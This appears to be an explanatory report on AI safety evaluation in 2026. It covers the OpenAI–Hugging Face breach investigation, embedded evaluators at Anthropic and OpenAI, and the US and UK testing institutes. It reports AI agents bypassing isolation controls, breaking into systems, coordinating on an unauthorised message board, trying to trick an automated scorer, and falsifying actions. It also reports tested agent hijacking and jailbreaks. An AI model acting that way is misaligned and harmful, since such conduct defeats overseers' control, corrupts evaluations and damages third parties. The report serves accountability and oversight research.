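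Separate testers also add testing capacity. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation and does not promise to cover every major model. As of May 2026 it had not published time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, but AISI had tested GPT-5.5 for cyber skills and Opus 4.7 for sabotage. If METR and AISI had merged their testing to save money, they might have covered fewer models.

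Longer tasks are one possible replacement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes another, which is to study incidents inside AI companies, whether the companies' own agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the companies' research. A more capable model does not make this evidence obsolete the way it does a fixed set of tasks, but outsiders can collect it only if a company opens its internal records to them.

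## Who investigates when something goes wrong: the Hugging Face breach and embedded evaluators

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine internal records that it would not normally show to a tester. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments as a way to confirm OpenAI's safety claims or add evidence to them. An investigation, by contrast, starts after something has gone wrong and may contradict those claims.

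### The breach and the people OpenAI invited

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with some of their safeguards switched off. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

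OpenAI hired advisers including the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It turned to METR and Redwood Research to study the models' behaviour. On 28 July, METR had published a proposal for AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers, The Decoder reported. METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day.

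Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist carried out the investigation and published their results in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI chose the dates they could study and agreed on seven questions with them. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the other, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

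The agreement left out three questions that were in the proposal: whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the quality of the company's own investigation. The researchers could therefore establish much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

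### What the investigators could see

OpenAI first offered the researchers two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It gave them 1.2 million entries from an unauthorised message board that the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask the company for any further data.

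The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could have missed agents that behaved differently. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, including some from the earlier set. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that wrote each one, and concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that they had only a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board. The sampling was a useful check on what OpenAI had supplied, though it assumed that the company's copy of the board was largely complete.

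The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis and checked what they could by hand. A transcript of one million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read, and many transcripts were several times longer. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that the AI analysts made mistakes and might have been too charitable to the agents, and they could not rule out that the analysts had lied.

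This could be a serious blind spot, because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack and belonged to the company under investigation. A competitor's model could have analysed a sample of the transcripts as a check, if OpenAI had been willing to share them with it.

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but the company gave the investigators free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which they estimated was worth about $400,000. They used it to analyse OpenAI's data, so it was closer to a covered expense than a fee, but they could not have done the work as quickly without it.

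OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could describe the terms of their work and say whether the redactions mattered. They disclosed, for example, that OpenAI had removed some details of how it trained and used the main model. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from the company. The terms were better than in June, when METR needed OpenAI's approval for its entire post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

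### What the two August reports added to each other

OpenAI and the outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The outside report also changed the explanation of why the agents did it. In July, The Decoder had reported OpenAI's account that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about the automated scorer, so that they could trick it into passing them. Many had impossible tasks, and ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be attacked in the required way. A company that thought its agents were trying to steal the answers might only guard the answers better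 and keep giving the agents impossible tasks.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, and they warned that they could have missed subtler ones. Future investigators will have to check the records before relying on them.

OpenAI covered several subjects outside the investigators' agreement. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behaviour to May, more than two months before the breach, and called it a failure of alignment as much as security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen warning signs weeks beforehand and that the agents eventually gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems.

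The reports complement each other, but neither verifies the other. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job. The public had to rely on OpenAI and the advisers it had hired for an explanation of why earlier warnings had not prevented the breach.

### AISI's incident in its own tests

On 4 August, AISI disclosed a smaller incident of its own. During its tests in July, models had taken actions it had not sanctioned. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs.

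On the same day, OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. It attributed the incidents to how the tests were configured and controlled, combined with the models' growing abilities. AISI was probably one of the two partners.

AISI's figures include the runs in which nothing went wrong, so readers can see how often the problem occurred. The METR and Redwood investigators couldn't calculate a similar rate for the Hugging Face agents, because they studied only those that had used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. But AISI's rate applies only to its own test conditions and depends on what it counted as unsanctioned.

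A public institute has no product to sell or investors to reassure, which should make it easier to admit a mistake. But AISI has a reputation for careful testing to protect, and it needs developers to keep giving it access to their models, which a developer could use an incident like this as a reason to refuse. AISI still published within weeks. That is a good sign, although outsiders can't know whether any tester has kept other incidents to itself.

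AISI ran the tests and also counted the violations, so someone else should check the count. Parliamentary committees can question its directors and government auditors can examine its spending, but neither is well placed to judge an AI agent's transcripts. METR and Redwood have the skills, but AISI has supported METR and worked with Redwood, so they would not be entirely independent. The US centre might have been a natural reviewer, but it said nothing publicly in the same months.

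An outside reviewer could check AISI's findings inexpensively by examining a random sample of the 112 runs that AISI considered clean. If AISI had missed violations in ten of those runs, a reviewer who examined 30 and recognised every violation would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Repeating all 122 runs would cost more and might not show whether AISI had missed any violations, because the models could behave differently the second time.

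### The September pledges

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI developer with continuing access to its models and staff. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to bringing in such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment that day and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

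Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

The negotiators also discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would make it harder for secrets to reach a competitor, but it would also divide a small group of specialists between companies, so METR would need separate teams for Anthropic and OpenAI.

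### The terms announced by December

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun work with employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Access | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with office space, company computers and internal systems | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
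| SecureBio | Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Faculty (part of Accenture) | Anthropic | Capabilities, behaviour and resistance to attack | Still under discussion in October | Limited rights to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months | OpenAI chooses which employees they can talk to |
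| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Versions of the model and records from the run | Only one training run in the first phase |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings | OpenAI | Problems that arise during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

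METR has the strongest published terms at Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company cannot veto METR's findings and can demand only narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what was removed. New evaluators start with less access and need approval to publish. This gives Anthropic time to learn whether it can trust them, but may also discourage them from upsetting the company early on.

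Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce will disclose what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

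OpenAI's first phase does not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this work, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected the relationships to deepen. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027.

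The blogger thezvi observed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Evaluators who study only models could miss a decision by managers to ignore a test result. METR's role at Anthropic is broader because it includes the company's practices.

### Who pays the embedded evaluators

METR and Transluce take no payment for their work, though OpenAI provides Transluce with computing power, equipment and desks. Apollo's general policy is to charge the companies it evaluates a fair market price.

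Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's conditions for independence require evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate, but a valuable partnership could create a similar conflict, because Accenture might lose more by damaging the partnership than by giving up the evaluation contract.

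Goodfire's independence is also in question. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Even without that history, its work at OpenAI looks more like contract research than an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That work may still make the models safer.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

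Between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He added that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

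OpenAI rejected these accounts. It said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which a company spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed this. OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing evidence that OpenAI holds.

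Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals could make investigations harder, because employees who do not know what they may say to an evaluator will probably say less. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The August investigators relied on OpenAI staff to explain how the company had assembled its data and to suggest what the agents were doing.

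Apollo's terms do little to help an employee who is nervous about raising concerns. If someone outside the approved group contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Written rules on what employees may share, and a right to talk privately, would protect both the company's secrets and employees who have concerns.

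Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it has not stopped. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. In November, METR was one of the four assessors. But OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first embedded assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

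### METR's money and independence

METR can refuse companies' money because it has other donors. On 14 August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million. The figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years, but METR has clearly become a much larger organisation. The new commitments are about seven times the US centre's annual budget, but less than AISI receives in a year.

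METR plans to spend the money on work including risk assessments, incident investigations and tests of monitoring systems. Unless it trains newcomers, it will have to recruit people AISI and the developers also want.

Not every evaluator can rely on private donations. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needed "a viable business model". A small organisation without METR's donors may have to accept developers' fees or turn down the work. A public grant could give it another option, but some of its income would then depend on ministers.

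Evaluators also need to protect what they learn. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its computer systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The risk grows as evaluators get deeper access, because attackers who cannot get into Anthropic or OpenAI may try METR instead.

### Do private evaluators see more and move faster than governments?

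Private evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI decided which dates METR and Redwood could examine, and it decides whether Transluce gets any further access it requests. Evaluators can publicise a refusal, which might embarrass the company, but they cannot force it to hand over documents.

AISI has the same weakness, even though it is part of a government. AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI later said it had fixed the problem. But AISI did not have the access it needed to properly test the final version and confirm the fix, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

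A government can compel companies to disclose information, but usually through bodies other than its safety institute. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court can order a company to produce records that it would never volunteer to an evaluator. But lawsuits are slow, and lawyers may still need METR or AISI to explain what the records mean.

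The evidence that private evaluators move faster is weak. METR and Redwood published four weeks after reaching their agreement with OpenAI, which was quick for such a complicated incident. But AISI disclosed its own July incident even sooner. That was a simpler task, because AISI already had the records and did not have to negotiate for them. The speed of an investigation may depend more on access than on whether the investigators work for a government.

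The claim that they see more is stronger. METR and Redwood read the private reasoning of agents that had carried out a real attack, and METR now has access to Anthropic's internal systems. In November METR published a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research. NPR reported that Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development had led some researchers to call for new regulation. AISI's directors warned about the same trend later that month, but many of the figures in their letter came from the developers. An evaluator inside a company is better placed to check such figures than an institute that mainly tests finished models.

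### What embedded evaluators leave for national institutes

Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training and internal use, long before release, which reduces the need for national institutes to place their own teams inside every developer. If METR already does this well at Anthropic, a second team from AISI asking the same questions would take up staff time at both organisations and might find little more.

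Embedded evaluators do not replace an institute's work on national security. OpenAI's four assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, not on how much a model could help a foreign government or criminal group attack a power grid. AISI can get advice on that question from the security services. At Anthropic, SecureBio covers part of the risk from biological weapons, but a private organisation may not have access to secret intelligence about who is trying to make them.

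Someone also needs to check the evaluators. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and has begun to examine similar incidents at Anthropic. Its experience at one company should help it at the other, but a mistake in its methods could affect its conclusions about both. AISI could reanalyse a sample of METR's evidence with different tools, for example by using another developer's model to read transcripts that GPT-5.6 Sol summarised. This redundancy would be useful and would take much less work than repeating the whole investigation. AISI supports METR, so it would need to disclose that connection.

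The companies would first have to let institutes see the evidence. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its announcement mentions no government recipient. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though AISI's directors have warned that companies may keep their most powerful models in-house for months. A confidential copy for AISI would let government experts check the findings on those models without making OpenAI's secrets public.

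## The US centre stops publishing, 2026

The US centre has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, so it would be an obvious choice to check what private evaluators find inside American AI companies. But in June 2026 it stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, reportedly on instructions from the White House. It continued to test models for the government, so the change mainly affected the public and other researchers, who could no longer see new assessments.

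### Three names and a change of mandate

The US centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its early publications, listed by NIST, included draft guidance to help developers assess and reduce risks, and reports on tests it ran with AISI on unreleased models.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mandate was partly about competition with China, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also had to compare American systems with those of rivals, track the spread of foreign AI and look for security flaws and foreign influence in it. It became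 American companies' main government contact for testing. CAISI kept testing models, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

The centre took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence" in September. The new name was in use by 12 October, but it does not seem to have brought a new mandate. The changes in who controlled the centre's work and who could read it were more important that year.

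### What the centre found before it fell silent

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other government agencies.

The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were much larger. CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker gives an AI agent malicious instructions to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow these instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with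 8% for the American models.

Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". The hijacking result is more useful than that slogan, because a company choosing a model for an agent needs to know how easily an outsider could take control of it. The jailbreak result is less useful for judging the danger from criminals, because they can download a DeepSeek model and remove many of its safeguards anyway. That danger depends more on the model's abilities.

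CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. It was the most capable Chinese model the centre had assessed, but about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Such estimates help defenders judge how long they have to prepare. If the same gap applied to hacking, a Chinese model that anyone could download might match Claude Mythos Preview's April results by about December 2026. But CAISI's figure combines many skills, so the gap for hacking could be longer or shorter.

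DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model that CAISI evaluated in November 2025, are open-weight, so CAISI could test them without their developers' permission. Its work on American models was mostly private. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but it had published reports on only a handful of models.

### The May agreements

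On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed it to test their models before and after release. A spokesperson told Axios that the centre's existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on updated terms.

Developers often give the centre versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The centre therefore already had a way to combine its methods with other agencies' secret knowledge.

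Later that month the Commerce Department took the section about the agreements off its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that the White House had ordered the removal. Two unnamed sources told Transformer in July that the testing had continued.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked parts of the draft, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June.

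The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified method of measuring how well AI models can hack. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), they also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government early access to such a model.

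The government can have that access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. The May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order does not require a licence or government approval for a new model.

The Commerce Department still had some role. Trump added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult, and Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists NIST among the agencies given tasks. But the NSA was to run the classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

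On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not publish the document, say what the tests would measure or give a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether or how the agencies have divided the testing.

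### When publication stopped

The US centre stopped publishing in early June 2026. Other dates in news coverage refer to related events. In May the Commerce Department removed its page about the agreements, and in August Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped.

The evidence for June comes mainly from a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed people said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal's story appeared on a Tuesday in the week after Trump signed the order, which makes the date 9 June. The instruction probably came between 2 and 9 June.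 This fits NIST's list of the centre's publications, where the newest item on 4 June was still the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

No official has publicly confirmed the instruction. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. The halt is better established than the reason for it. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre was still not publishing its research in November.

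If the pause was meant to last only until the new framework was ready, it should have ended in August or soon afterwards. The framework may not have been fully working by then. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, did not say whether any company had started using it. But that explanation becomes less convincing the longer the centre goes without publishing.

### How much do the US agencies duplicate each other?

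Some unnamed officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, though some of them may have been protecting their own department's role. OpenAI also wanted a stronger CAISI, but it too had an interest in the outcome, since security agencies might be more willing than a familiar civilian tester to delay a release.

Several other parts of the government had also started testing or using advanced models:

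| Body | What it does with AI models | Overlap with the US centre |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Runs classified tests of hacking ability and seeks models for its own use | Large for cyber tests |
| CISA | Helps to design the new framework and has access to Mythos Preview | Some, although its main job is defending networks |
| Treasury | Shares responsibility for the framework and its threshold | Small, unless it runs tests itself |
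| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Grades models' performance in selected subjects | Small so far |

Executive Gov's *Tim Kosiba* quotes Kosiba as saying the NSA wants "access to all the models". This could mean using a service hosted by the developer, running a model on government computers or using one to test the security of classified networks. The agency is therefore a potential customer as well as a tester, and part of the access it wants is unrelated to checking whether a model is safe to release.

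People familiar with the matter told DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, that CISA had full access to the model by mid-June but no clear guidance from the White House. NIST, the centre's parent body, opened another evaluation programme in July. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the programme would use exclusive data to grade models. Its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026) in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. The programme measures how well models do useful work, not whether they are dangerous.

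The usual reason for involving several agencies is that some tests need classified knowledge. For example, a realistic test of an attack on a military network could reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. A civilian body may not be allowed to see that information, and publishing the test might help an attacker.

This is a good reason for the NSA to take part, but a weaker one for it to set up a separate programme. The TRAINS Taskforce already brought in experts from other agencies, and the May agreements already allowed classified testing. Under that arrangement, the NSA and the centre could complement each other: the NSA would supply knowledge of threats, and the centre its methods and relationships with developers. If they now run separate cyber tests on the same models, they are closer to substitutes.

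A separate NSA test could still be useful redundancy if it used different methods and caught something the centre had missed. It would also have to fit into the 30 days the order allows. If three agencies each wanted two weeks with a model, taking turns would require six weeks, so they would have to work at the same time, share results or drop some tests.

In August the White House told developers that the new programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, Executive Gov reported. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking are both open-weight. The government has therefore added testers for American companies' closed models, but the centre has stopped publishing what it learns about Chinese open-weight models.

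### What independent organisations could replace

Independent organisations could replace much of the work the centre used to publish. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight Chinese model, run public benchmarks on it and compare it with American models. METR and Epoch AI already publish measurements of this kind. But they may have different priorities, and no independent organisation has a presidential instruction to track Chinese models.

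Independent organisations can also investigate incidents, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face breach. They supplied public evidence that no US government testing body was providing. The Associated Press reported that the US centre kept a low profile during 2026 as developers disclosed their models' involvement in cyber attacks.

In October 2026 Scale AI, a private company that builds tests for governments and businesses, published DualChem, a benchmark that it worked on with the centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

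DualChem is a good example of complementary work. Scale knew how to build a large test, while the government knew more about the risks and chose chemistry as the subject. Scale also kept the questions private. But Scale has a commercial reason to promote this approach, and its head of policy said it could build similar tests in any subject the government wanted. An official report from the centre would have given readers the view of a body that doesn't sell tests.

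Independent organisations have no substitute for secret intelligence about weapons and threats. Private evaluators can hire former officials, but those officials can't bring classified files with them.

The centre's official standing is also hard to replace. It has testing agreements with five major developers and represents the government in its dealings with them. It has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems before purchase. A developer whose system does poorly in those evaluations could lose government business. A non-profit can embarrass a company but has no role in federal purchasing.

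But official standing has not given the centre much influence. Transformer reported that the centre was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The centre's staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but their findings apparently had little effect on the decision. The developers' reports on these models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the US centre found. The centre may have reported its findings privately, but the public has little evidence of what would be lost without the centre.

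AISI could fill some of the gap, since its public reports are as useful to Americans as to anyone else. A request in September to withhold new models from UK testers made AISI a less reliable backup.

### Directors leave and officials move towards the White House

The centre lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign four days after he started. Unnamed sources told the Journal that some officials believed the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

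In October, reports suggested that the White House was taking more direct control of the centre. The news website The Information, citing an unnamed White House official, said that three senior members of the centre would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a summary published by CNA. In November, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

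The Information also cited a senior Commerce official who said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, around April. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when he reportedly told it to stop publishing. The June dispute would then have been partly about how to run the centre, as well as a contest between rival agencies.

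Critics fear that the White House could politicise the centre's work, and change or suppress findings that the technology industry disliked. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favoured secrecy and would push aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The halt in publication is the best evidence for these fears, although it does not show that anyone has altered a finding.

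Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 support this view, because good tests are of little use if decision-makers ignore them. An adviser in the White House could explain a test result before a decision is made, while an office inside NIST may not hear about the decision until afterwards.

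The centre needs money, since its $10 million a year is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and said AISI had almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that AISI receives between $80 million and $90 million a year. AISI also has more than three times as many staff, which suggests that the US centre has about 30. Losing three senior people from such a small group could weaken its testing, even if they gained influence in their new jobs.

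The UK's experience suggests that a safety institute can have political influence and still publish. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, yet the institute publishes results that are uncomfortable for developers and ministers. Moving the US centre's leaders closer to the president need not keep it from publishing. The danger is that officials can stop its reports without giving a public reason.

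Congress could reduce that danger. In July Transformer described a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would give the centre a legal basis and raise its funding to $20 million. A separate draft would authorise $100 million. A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not necessarily protect its reports. To protect them, Congress would need to require the centre to publish its findings, with an exception for classified material and a public notice whenever officials used that exception.

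## The UK institute loses access to new models, September 2026

AISI kept publishing test results after the US centre stopped, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. In September 2026 Anthropic released its most advanced model without giving it to AISI first. The White House then reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI their newest models until US agencies had reviewed them.

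### From the release of Mythos 5.1 to the minister's speech

On 1 September Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards on biology and cyber security, was for approved organisations only. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

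Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, confirmed this in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, who leads a parliamentary committee on business and trade. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes de Zoete as writing that Anthropic had made clear when it released the model that no organisation outside the US had it.

Anthropic's reasons are less certain. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked it to exclude AISI, but they had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises a Financial Times article. Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access, in the US and abroad, as soon as possible. The US government therefore had some influence over who received the model next, but that doesn't prove it ordered Anthropic to exclude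 AISI.

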